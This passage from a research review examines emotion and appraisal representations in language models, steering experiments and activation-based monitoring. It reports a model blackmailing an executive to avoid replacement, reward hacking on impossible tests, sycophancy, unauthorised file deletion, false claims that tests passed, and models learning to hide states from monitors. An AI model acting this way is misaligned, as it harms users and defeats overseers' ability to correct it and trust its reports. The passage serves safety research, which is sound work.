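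Researchers could separate self-appraisal from prediction by testing whether a model's evaluations depend on facts about itself that are absent from the text. For example, they could impair a model's arithmetic without mentioning this in the text, then give it and an intact copy the same unfinished calculation. If the model appraises its own situation, its reading for coping potential should be lower than the intact copy's before it makes a mistake, while its reading for another person doing the same calculation should stay the same. A model that only predicted the Assistant's reactions from the text should not show this difference.

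### Does the difference matter for behaviour?

Whether a model appraises its own situation or only predicts a character's emotions often won't matter for predicting what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that models perform tasks by playing the Assistant, so the representations they use for characters affect their own behaviour. A model that writes what it predicts a desperate Assistant would do may behave the same way as one that has appraised its own situation as desperate.

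The two explanations make different predictions when the character changes. If a model's evaluations belong to the character it is playing, a new role could change its response to the same event. In Gilg and colleagues' study, for example, steering with the preference vector made the evil character more evil but did not measurably make the Assistant more evil. New stories about how people cope with failure could also change how the Assistant copes with it. If a model appraised its own situation independently of any character, its evaluations should be more stable across roles. To predict how a chatbot will respond to a setback, we may therefore need to know which character it is playing as well as what went wrong.

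## Do emotion representations change a model's behaviour as emotions change people's?

Steering a model's emotion vectors changes what the model does as well as how it sounds. For example, adding the "desperate" vector makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more likely to cheat on a programming task, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its text. Some of these changes resemble the effects of emotion on people, and others are the opposite. There is little evidence so far on whether steering produces the changes that would favour appraisal theory over its rivals.

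### What an emotion should change

Appraisal theorists hold that evaluating an event also prepares a person to respond to it. Someone who appraises a dog as dangerous and hard to control watches it, stops thinking about other things and wants to get away. Fear inclines people to avoid a threat, anger to confront someone and guilt to make amends. These tendencies make sense given the appraisals. For example, confronting somebody is useful only if that person caused the problem and might give way.

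A model that fits the theory should therefore choose different actions, not just write in an anxious or angry tone. Emotions that are equally unpleasant and intense should still lead to different actions. Most of the experiments below add an emotion vector directly, so they test whether the emotion changes the model's actions, but not whether an appraisal would have produced the emotion.

### Blackmail and cheating

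In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Alex can either do nothing or threaten to expose the affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

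They also studied reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the task. They gave Claude seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give their sums immediately. A function that checks a few numbers and then applies the formula passes the tests but gives wrong answers for other lists.

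The table shows how often Claude blackmailed the executive and how often it cheated on the list task. The steering strength was 0.05, meaning the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation in that layer.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
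| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to 0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of the "calm" vector increased over the same range. Vectors of the same strength have the same length, so a general disturbance of the model can't explain their opposite effects.

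Valence doesn't explain the results either, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering away from "nervous" increased it, and Claude then expressed few moral doubts. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. One might expect anger to lead to an attack like this rather than a bargain, but Claude has also learned from many novels, in which an enraged character might do the same.

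Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the belief. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it told the user that they might be painting with "extraordinary intuition". At −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it had without steering.

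### Could word choice explain it?

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* found that lowering arousal made models refuse more requests, and raising it made them refuse fewer. On one set of harmless questions, refusals rose from 20% to 86%, and on a set of harmful requests they fell from 87% to 5%. Steering along nine random directions had little effect. The paper offers a simple explanation for this and similar effects. Typical words of refusal, such as "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from typical words of compliance, such as "sure", so steering makes one group more likely. Once a reply has begun with "sorry", a refusal usually follows.

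A change of tone could therefore explain the whole effect on refusals. It explains the list task less naturally, because there Claude has to notice a pattern in the tests and write a function that exploits it. When the researchers steered away from "calm", Claude cheated this way with outbursts in capital letters. When they steered towards "desperate", it did so in composed, businesslike prose, which is the best evidence that an emotion vector can change an action without changing the tone.

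Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, draws a different conclusion from the same transcripts. Peiris suggests that the model represents its situation, for example as an agent running out of options, rather than an emotion. The "desperate" vector would then capture this situation because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris argues that if desperation were causing the cheating, more of it should make the text look desperate. Appraisal theory doesn't require this, because it treats expression and readiness to act as separate parts of an emotion, and desperate people can cheat without looking desperate.

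This alternative is closer to appraisal theory than Peiris's contrast implies, because an agent with few options left has low coping potential. Peiris proposes checking whether features that represent the situation become active before the "desperate" vector does, as an appraisal theorist would expect. A further test would be to remove the "desperate" vector and see whether those features still lead to cheating. If they did, that would favour Scherer's view that appraisals affect behaviour directly over Lazarus's view that they affect it through the emotion.

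### Control and performance

Steering a model along dominance, which is related to coping potential, also affects how well it performs tasks. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 8B along valence, arousal and dominance, using sparse autoencoder features that changed when a prompt assigned the model a different emotional state. They tested the steered model on reasoning, writing and safety, and as an agent that plans a task, decides whether to revise the plan, and carries it out.

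The agent completed 28% more tasks with moderately raised dominance than with no steering. Arousal worked best when slightly raised and valence when slightly lowered, each giving an improvement of about 16%. The agent also revised its plans 37.6% less often with positive dominance than with negative dominance, much as people who feel in control tend to stick to a plan. Slightly lowering valence reduced unsafe outputs by 52.7%. High dominance reduced them by 68.3%, although the model then often gave a generic refusal.

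Performance usually peaked at moderate settings and fell at the extremes. Sun, Li and colleagues compare this with the old finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. But strong steering in any direction can damage a model, which would produce a similar curve. When they steered with random features on a logic test as a control, the variation in performance across valence settings fell from 34.1% to 3.4%, so the choice of features clearly matters on that test. The reported improvements are still probably too large, because they picked the best setting for each measure after seeing the results, and the best of several settings will often beat the neutral one by luck.

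### Fear, anger and risk

Anger and fear are again a sharper test. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people judge risks pessimistically and choose cautiously, whereas angry people feel more in control and take more risks, as happy people do. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) reviews this work and notes that the effect does not always appear. In a recent large experiment, emotions carried over from an unrelated event did not significantly change people's willingness to take risks.

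Zhou tested whether fear makes a model more cautious about earthquake damage. A version of Qwen that processes images rated the safety of 65 buildings from photographs. It identified 27% of the 37 unsafe buildings and rated none of the others unsafe. Zhou then extracted a fear direction from emotional photographs that showed no structural damage. Adding this direction while the model assessed the buildings raised the share of unsafe buildings it identified to 75.7%. Subtracting the direction stopped it from rating any building unsafe. A happiness direction and random directions of the same length had no significant effect.

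A model could find more unsafe buildings by seeing damage better or by demanding less evidence. To separate the two, Zhou used signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of unsafe buildings the model condemns, $F$ is the share of other buildings it condemns, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

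Here $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two groups apart, and $c$ measures how much evidence it needs before condemning a building. With the fear direction, $c$ fell from 1.35 to −0.16 and $d'$ fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model condemned buildings more readily and was slightly worse at telling the two groups apart. Zhou's figures imply that it wrongly condemned 10 of the 28 other buildings.

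This looks like human caution, and the effect carried over to a task unrelated to the original photographs. The result would be more informative about appraisal if Zhou had also tried an anger direction. If anger made the model just as ready to condemn buildings, the cause would be unpleasant agitation in general. If anger made it less ready, as the human findings suggest, a difference in something like perceived control would better explain the effect.

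Results from strategic games are less consistent. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models with six emotions while the models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The models' choices changed, but often unstably. Some models barely responded, and others shifted their choices in the opposite direction from people.

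If a model steered with a fear vector doesn't make fearful choices, part of the reason may be that the vector didn't produce much fear, though fear could also work differently in models. When Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models to name their current emotion, steering with the fear vector made "fear" the most likely answer in at most 7 of the 88 layers they tried, even at high strengths. The anger vector made "anger" the most likely answer in up to 29.

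### A preference that outlasts the steering

Emotions also change what people want, and the change can outlast the event. In the zone experiments from the previous section, Berg and Kaiser looked for an effect of this kind that didn't depend on the words the model had written.

As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which attention can read later. The model first wrote the passages about both zones without steering. Berg and Kaiser then steered it only while it reprocessed the passages about one zone. The text was the same in every condition and steering was off when the model chose, so steering could have affected the choice only through the stored numbers.

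If $p_S$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of choosing the steered and the unsteered zone, the model's preference is

$$m=\log p_S-\log p_U,$$

and the effect of steering is the difference between $m$ with the altered cache and $m$ with the normal one. In five of the seven models, this effect rose as the steering became more pleasant and fell as it became more unpleasant. It reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid. Combining the two questions, the valence vector had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had smaller effects in the five models with a clear result. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so the steering had probably not just scrambled their record of the text.

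The link between valence and choice comes largely from post-training. In OLMo 2 32B, it was almost absent after pretraining and grew mainly when the developer trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector hardly changed over these stages, so post-training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

This is evidence of something like motivation, but only a narrow kind, because the model chose only between meaningless labels. The model also showed little tendency to restore pleasant states. After pleasant steering, OLMo 2 used a tool that could restore the steering in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% among models that had received no steering. It was much more likely to remove unpleasant steering.

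### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), is the most direct challenge to the idea that Claude has functional emotions. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation in light of its context and reorganising a person's processing in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it, and makes threatening details easier to remember. These changes last longer than a reflex and end when the situation is resolved.

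They find partial support for the first function. Claude evaluates the context of a conversation and forms representations that track its emotional significance, somewhat as appraisal does in people, but they consider Claude's emotion vectors too consistent. They find the evidence for the second function mixed, because the vectors change the output but so does any other feature of the context. They also see no narrowing of attention, faster decisions or lasting shift in motivation. They conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts, which is not enough for functional emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly describes the strongest evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

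Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model had emotions if its representations produced sustained changes in its attention and decisions. They don't require a body, a face or conscious feeling. They point out that a group of people under threat can show collective fear, with attention and decisions reorganised across many individuals.

### How uniform is fear?

The objection about consistency comes from brain research. Goldenberg and Gross cite Lindquist and colleagues' meta-analysis of hundreds of neuroimaging studies, which found that emotions such as fear do not consistently and specifically activate particular brain regions. Later studies found that activation patterns vary between people and between occasions, as Barrett's theory of constructed emotion would predict. If people construct each instance of fear anew through appraisal, a single "afraid" vector seems closer to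 the meaning of the word than to the emotion itself.

Part of this consistency comes from averaging over many stories, which removes the differences between them, so finding a single vector for fear doesn't show that the model represents every case of fear the same way. The variability in humans may also come partly from measurement, since brain scans are noisy and studies compare different people's brains, while researchers can read one model's activations exactly.

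Still, some behavioural evidence supports the objection. In the CoRE study, models appraised different cases of the same emotion more similarly than people did. Comparing a model's activations for fear of a mugger and fear of a storm, as suggested earlier, would also test the objection. If the activations differ in line with the appraisals, the model has the kind of flexibility that Goldenberg and Gross find missing.

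Appraisal theorists also disagree about how much instances of the same emotion should vary. If appraisals trigger a preprogrammed response, as Smith and Lazarus believe, all anger could have a common core. If each appraisal shapes the response separately, as Scherer and Ellsworth believe, two angry people may have less in common. A consistent anger vector is therefore a problem for theories like Scherer's and Ellsworth's, but not for those like Smith and Lazarus's.

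### Attention, speed and persistence

A vector added at one layer can redirect attention in later layers, because how much a token attends to each earlier token depends on the activations. This can happen even though, as Goldenberg and Gross rightly say, a model goes through a fixed sequence of calculations for each token. The blackmail and cheating experiments measured what Claude did, so they don't show whether its attention narrowed. To find out, researchers could place one threatening detail among many harmless ones in a long document, steer the model towards fear, and measure which details the later layers attend to and which ones the model recalls.

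A model's counterpart to decision speed is how much reasoning it writes before it acts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of this. Researchers took transcripts of real programming sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, then cut each one off just before that action and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects.

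Emotion vectors can change what a model says and can also make it deliberate more before it decides. This differs from the human pattern that Goldenberg and Gross describe, in which fear speeds up decisions about a threat. Anthropic compares the extra deliberation to rumination in people who feel bad. The effect isn't specific to emotions, since vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" also produced it.

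These results also seem to conflict with the finding that calm prevents blackmail, possibly because the two kinds of harm arise differently. Claude reasons its way to blackmail, so a vector that makes it less agitated can keep its reasoning from reaching that point. The destructive actions happen when the model doesn't stop to think, and a relaxed model may be less likely to stop.

Sofroniew and colleagues agree that their vectors differ from human emotions in persistence, since the vectors mostly follow the text at hand. But they point out that a transformer can use attention to recall an earlier state, so it may not need to keep that state active. Berg and Kaiser's cache experiment shows that such stored traces can influence a later choice.

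A lasting mood would have broader effects, since someone in a bad mood is also gloomier about things unrelated to its cause. Berg and Kaiser measured preferences between the zones themselves, but their method could test for moods if researchers altered the cache for one topic and then asked the model to judge the risks of another.

Such experiments could show which changes occur, but not which changes a state must cause to count as an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that is modelled on that of emotional people and driven by emotion representations. They say the mechanisms may be quite unlike human ones. Goldenberg and Gross reserve the term for states that reorganise processing. Claude could meet the first definition but not the second, even if both groups were right about what happens inside it.

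## Could appraisal readings be used to monitor a model?

Readings of how a task is going can give some warning that a model is about to cheat, but they raise far too many false alarms to use alone. Nobody appears to have tested a monitor built from appraisal vectors, so the evidence for one comes from studies of related measures.

### Who would want the readings?

A monitor based on appraisal readings would use a model's activations to estimate, at each turn, how much the task matters to the Assistant, how well it is going, and how much the Assistant can still do about it.

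Safety staff would use these estimates to tell when a model is likely to act rashly. Its text may not reveal this, since steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat without sounding desperate. A warning could prompt staff to read a transcript or pause an agent before it deletes files. The readings could also help them design tests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* points out that developers usually evaluate fresh copies of a model, and recommends first giving the copies a history of success and failure. In its experiment, which used no steering, Gemma 3 27B read an answer key 38 percentage points more often after having its answers repeatedly rejected.

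Researchers who study model welfare ask whether a model's circumstances are bad for the model itself. Some philosophers think this deserves attention now because there is a realistic possibility that models are conscious, and some think a system could have wellbeing without consciousness. Sceptics doubt that anyone can measure welfare in a model. Some also worry that welfare and safety conflict, because many safety tests deceive the model, which would be harder to justify if it had interests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company as "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude has morally important experiences or interests. Appraisal readings could not settle whether a model has such experiences or interests, but people who take the possibility seriously could use them to choose which situations to examine first.

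### What would appraisals add to "desperate"?

An emotion vector gives one number for what may be several evaluations. Someone who is desperate usually cares a great deal about an outcome, sees it slipping away and has few options left. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's "desperate" reading is

$$d=r+o+u,$$

where $r$ is how relevant the task is, $o$ is how badly it is going and $u$ is how little control the model has left.

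An agent looking for a backup of the deleted report might have readings of 4, 4 and 1 early on, when every search has failed but many drives remain. Later, the readings might be 4, 1 and 4, because the agent has recovered most of the report but has almost run out of tokens. Both sets total 9, so a monitor that read only "desperate" could not distinguish the two situations. The agent needs a better search method in the early case, and more tokens or permission to hand over an incomplete report in the later one.

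Using appraisal readings to monitor a model is a proposal that makes strong assumptions. Researchers would have to read the three evaluations separately, and the readings would have to be about the Assistant's own situation. So far, Tak and colleagues have separated appraisals only in a small model processing stories about people.

### What Anthropic has done with emotion readings

Sofroniew and colleagues propose using their emotion vectors as "real-time monitors during model operation". A strong reading for desperation or anger could trigger closer checks of the output, a human review or an attempt to calm the model.

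They report some evidence that this could work without steering. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each fifty times. In the versions that led to more blackmail, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active and the "calm" vector less active before Claude began its reply. These readings are useful for spotting a dangerous situation, but they are identical in all fifty runs of a version, so they cannot be used to predict which runs will end in blackmail.

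Anthropic also reports emotion readings in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "Emotion-related feature activations during answer thrashing and other reasoning difficulties". Answer thrashing is when a model keeps switching between answers. The card for Mythos Preview includes "Large-scale monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts", and its welfare assessment considers the model's "internal representations of emotion concepts", behaviour and self-reports. According to *Emotion Probes*, an independent summary of that card, Anthropic took readings on 450 questions about the model's circumstances. It treats agreement between readings, behaviour and self-reports as modest evidence that all three track something real.

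*Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's welfare findings, describes a later result in which introducing questions to Claude Mythos 5 as coming from the company's welfare team raised readings for joy and tranquillity and lowered those for sadness and fear. The introduction did not change the model's circumstances, so the readings may partly reflect the tone that the model adopts to suit the questioner.

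### A reading of how the task is going

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing appraisal monitoring. The researchers had three open models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging two versions of a program. The task went well in some stories and badly in others, but the instructions ruled out emotional words and any statement of how it was going. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave a direction the researchers call task badness, a concept close to low goal congruence.

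To check it, they told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the $N$th time and that the test run had taken $M$ seconds. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but did not rise similarly with the number of seconds.

They then gave the models programming tasks with contradictory tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. In Qwen3.6 27B, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of a typical activation over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the model cheated, task badness fell almost to its level on solvable tasks.

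The size of the rise separated cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of .77. This means that a randomly chosen cheating run has a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest run 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A live monitor would probably do worse, because the researchers measured the rise up to a point they located afterwards. A fixed alarm level would not work, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

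The pattern was weaker in Gemma 4 31B. In GPT-OSS 20B, task badness distinguished failure from success but did not show whether the model was about to cheat or fail honestly.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the direction into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for, which they call mood, and the remainder, the task part. This is a rough way to separate the readings and see which one to change. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on one task when they subtracted each direction at the same strength.

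| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
| Hard task, but making progress | 77% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

Subtracting task badness reduced cheating more than subtracting desperation did, so a reading of the situation can be more useful than a single emotion label. But most of that effect came from the mood part of task badness, a blend of desperation, shame, frustration and similar states. Subtracting "task is impossible", the direction nearest to low control, reduced cheating hardly more than subtracting nostalgia did, so reducing the sense of impossibility would not have been the best remedy on this task. The mood part may contain appraisals, since emotion vectors can include them, and the task part may contain material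 unrelated to the task.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. They used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They compared Qwen3 8B's activations just before and just after the words that satisfied the rule. On mathematics problems, the resulting reading was higher when the model said its answer was correct, and dropped just before the model changed course. Steering it downwards made the model reconsider more often.

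This also sounds like goal congruence. Yet when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a similar direction in their own model, it was almost at right angles to task badness. They suggest this may be because the two directions were built differently. The directions might also measure different things, with one tracking confidence in the present step and the other tracking accumulated failure over the whole task. A developer who wanted to monitor goal congruence would have to find out which direction, if either, measures it.

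### One bad turn in ten thousand

About half or more of the runs in these experiments ended in cheating. Serious misconduct is presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so a monitor with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms there.

Take an invented monitor that catches 90% of bad turns and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 1 turn in 10,000 is bad, a million turns contain 100 bad ones. The monitor flags 90 of those, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless turns. The chance that a flagged turn is really bad is

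$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}=\frac{90}{10{,}089}\approx0.9\%.$$

Staff would have to read about 112 flagged turns to find each bad one. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only saves a transcript for later or sends it to another program, but not if the flag shuts down the user's session.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it had the same accuracy and examined only the flagged turns, it would keep 81 of the bad ones and about 100 of the harmless ones, so roughly 45% of the remaining flags would be real. An appraisal reading would be a poor second check if the first was an emotion reading, because both come from the same activations, and a scene in a novel about a desperate character might set off both. A program that looks for edited test files would be more likely to make different mistakes.

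### Whose state is it?

A monitor also has to connect a reading to the right person, and emotion vectors are poor at this. Sofroniew and colleagues applied some of their vectors to transcripts from Claude's training. A few strong readings fit the Assistant's situation. The "panicked" vector became active when Claude had to make someone a moderator and found that no such user existed, and the "frustrated" vector became active when a program on the screen didn't respond as expected. But most strong readings came from role-play and other deliberately emotional text, or from emotional material that Claude was reading.

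Restricting the monitor to the Assistant's own words would remove many false alarms, such as those caused by a frightened user. It would not help when the Assistant writes dialogue for a frightened character, because the vectors respond to whoever is speaking. Appraisal readings would have the same weakness unless researchers could link them to the Assistant's goals, as test 4 requires.

The vectors also respond mainly to the current words, so a high reading may last only a phrase. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues averaged readings over the model's whole turn in Qwen and Gemma. In GPT-OSS, the direction was valid only at the boundaries between turns, so they took the reading there. A developer would therefore need to work out where to take readings in each new model.

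Emotions that a character has but does not express are even harder to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify them while looking for a lasting emotional state. It was right 76% of the time when the character was writing an unrelated story and 83% of the time when the character was discussing other people. But it did not generalize to ordinary documents, so it would make a poor monitor.

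The search also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, such as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them show anger. A monitor that read only the "angry" vector might miss such cases. One that also read the deflected version might catch them, but could also flag harmless stories, such as one about a patient shop assistant.

### Training against the monitor

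Developers who detect an unwanted state in a model may want to train it away. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotion may leave the underlying representation in place and teach the model to conceal it. They think this concealment could extend to other kinds of secrecy.

Penalising the internal reading instead of the expression would not remove the risk. Training favours any change that lowers the reading, including one that moves the same information to a direction the monitor doesn't measure. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar concern that if Anthropic relies on self-reports and emotion representations to assess welfare, it may end up optimising those measures.

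Training can distort a reading even when nobody is trying to change it. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3 8B to pick an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Afterwards, the preferred word had the highest value reading of the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers asked some of these copies to use their preferred word when naming parts of a program, the copies wrote fewer comments and less code, as the original model did when steered towards high value. Using the word made them behave more confidently without making the program more likely to work. A developer would therefore have to recalibrate a monitor after each round of training.

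Suppressing the state itself can also do damage. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted twice as much task badness as in the table above, Qwen stopped cheating altogether. But in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. It still solved the solvable version of the task every time, so an ordinary ability test would not have revealed the problem. A low reading can therefore come from a model that no longer detects its failures.

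More encouragingly, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning Gemma on its own narrated solutions lowered both its frustration and its rule-breaking, even when the tuned and original models received identical conversation histories. Hiding frustration would not by itself explain the drop in rule-breaking. However, the results are preliminary, and the training might have reduced rule-breaking in some way other than by lowering frustration. One safeguard would be to keep several probes out of training and check whether their readings improve too.

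### Asking the model

Monitoring a model by asking it to evaluate its own work requires no access to its activations. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, including programming, science questions and moral judgements. After each answer, the model rated the effort needed, its understanding and its ability, as well as pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance. It rated its confidence last, so that this rating would not influence the others.

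For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted wrong answers better than confidence. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. That overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the candidates, so the gain could not be negative. The more convincing finding is that the same two ratings were repeatedly the best. Effort was usually best for tasks that needed reasoning, while ability or confidence was more often best for recalling facts.

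Ability is close to coping potential, and effort is one of Smith and Ellsworth's original dimensions. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added very little on their own. Asking a model how hard a task was therefore seems more useful for predicting errors than asking how pleasant it was. The poor result for goal relevance is less informative, because the prompt didn't specify whose goal.

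The researchers also had models consider these ratings before answering hard questions, and let them decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. The table shows its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

| What Claude considered first | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 32.2% |
| Confidence | 35.2% |
| Ability | 37.4% |
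| Effort | 39.4% |
| All three | 41.5% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly improved, scoring 52.4% when forced to answer and at most 53.2% when allowed to decline. Its advance ratings contained useful information, but it rarely used them to decline a question.

A model could produce good ratings without monitoring itself, by recognising the kinds of question that models tend to get wrong. However, the ratings largely kept their predictive value after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for outside estimates of difficulty, and larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. This suggests that the ratings depend partly on the model as well as the question. Whether they reflect genuine introspection remains unclear. The study also examined honest mistakes rather than cheating, and a model that finds a way to cheat might truthfully report little effort.

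The evidence on emotions added by steering gives less reason to trust self-reports. In the experiments by Ferrara and by Lin and colleagues, Qwen models steered towards pain or fear rarely or never named the feeling. A model might detect such a change and still fail to name it, particularly if it was trained to deny having feelings. Berg and Kaiser's OLMo model tended to remove unpleasant steering when it had a tool to do so. Letting a model change its situation may therefore reveal more than asking it how it feels.

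*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* cites work by Martorell and Bianchi on states that arise in ordinary conversation. They measured a model's self-reports using the probabilities it gave to possible answers, rather than the text it wrote. These reports tracked the probe readings in some models, but only weakly in Gemma 3.

Disagreement between a model's internal readings and its own ratings might be the most useful signal. If an agent's internal reading of task badness has risen for ten turns while it rates its ability as high, it may be misjudging its progress or may have found a way around the task. Researchers could test this by pausing runs like those in *Breaking Bad* at regular intervals, asking the agent for its ratings, and checking whether a mismatch predicts cheating better than the internal reading alone.

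## Does reasoning through appraisals improve a model's grasp of emotion?

Models predict people's appraisals better when given the person's explanation of the event, but most do worse when they write the explanation themselves. Training on appraisal reasoning looks more promising, though the closest thing to a controlled comparison shows a gain of only about one percentage point.

The idea is to have a model work out what an event means to someone before it names an emotion or gives advice. Suppose a user writes, in an invented example, "I got the team leader job. Priya applied too, and I was the one who talked her into it." A model that answers immediately may recognise a promotion, conclude that the user is proud and offer congratulations. With an appraisal step, it would first consider questions like these:

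| Question | What the message suggests |
|---|---|
| Does this matter to the user? | Yes, and Priya's feelings probably matter too |
| Did it help or hurt? | It helped the user and may have hurt Priya |
| Who caused it? | The user encouraged Priya to apply |
| How certain is the user about what comes next? | Unclear, as we don't know how Priya reacted |
| What can the user do about it? | Unclear |

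The model might then infer some guilt as well as pride, and suggest talking to Priya. The step helps here because it makes the model use the second sentence. It also gives the model more chances to be wrong. The message doesn't contain answers to the last two questions, and a model that guesses "Priya will never forgive me" may then infer despair that the user doesn't feel.

### Whose reasoning helps?

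Sun and colleagues tested the appraisal step on the CAREBench stories. They gave the same six models each story alone, then with the writer's own explanations, and then with explanations the model had written on the writer's behalf. The table shows how the scores changed relative to the story alone. Lower appraisal error and a higher F1 score for negative emotion labels are improvements.

| | Appraisal error, writer's reasoning | Appraisal error, model's reasoning | Negative labels, writer's reasoning | Negative labels, model's reasoning |
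|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −.019 | +.017 | −.009 | −.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | −.022 | +.011 | −.003 | −.103 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −.036 | +.020 | −.010 | −.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.052 | −.033 | +.005 | −.073 |
| PsyLLM | −.002 | +.022 | −.029 | −.039 |
| EmoLLaMA | −.009 | +.001 | +.009 | −.017 |

The writer's reasoning improved every model's appraisal predictions. The models' own reasoning made these predictions worse for every model except Llama, and lowered the negative label score for all six. That score fell from .63 to about .53 for GPT-5.2, below the human observers' .56.

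These two conditions differ in information as well as in the quality of the reasoning. A writer's explanation contains facts that the story leaves out, while a model can only draw out what is already there or add mistakes. The improvement therefore shows that more information helps, not that reasoning does. Even the writer's explanations hardly changed the label scores in the table. With them, models found more of the emotions that the writer had chosen, but also named more that the writer hadn't. Most models did improve when Sun and colleagues pooled the labels across stories.

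Sun and colleagues suggest that models do worse with their own reasoning partly because they exaggerate emotional language. Explaining how much the cancelled Disneyland flight had mattered, Claude wrote, "I'd never felt so helpless." The writer had said only that it mattered a lot, because it was the family's first trip there and they had wanted to create memories with their children. A model that reads Claude's version might reasonably infer that the writer also felt despair. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen also became less accurate about how negative the writers felt, which fits this explanation. To confirm it, researchers would need to check that the models had become less accurate by overestimating how negative the writers felt.

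Sun and colleagues may have made the problem worse by adding the reasoning to the story under the heading "My Situation", where a model could easily mistake its own guesses for the writer's words. A model that reasons and answers in one go might treat its guesses with more caution, but they had switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes after a pilot study found no significant benefit from them.

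They also gave the four open models the writer's explanation of one appraisal dimension at a time. Explanations of accountability, control and certainty improved predictions on those dimensions for most models, while explanations of relevance and congruence helped less. This suggests that a chatbot would gain more from asking who was responsible, or what the user felt able to do, than from asking whether the event was good or bad.

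### Training on appraisal reasoning

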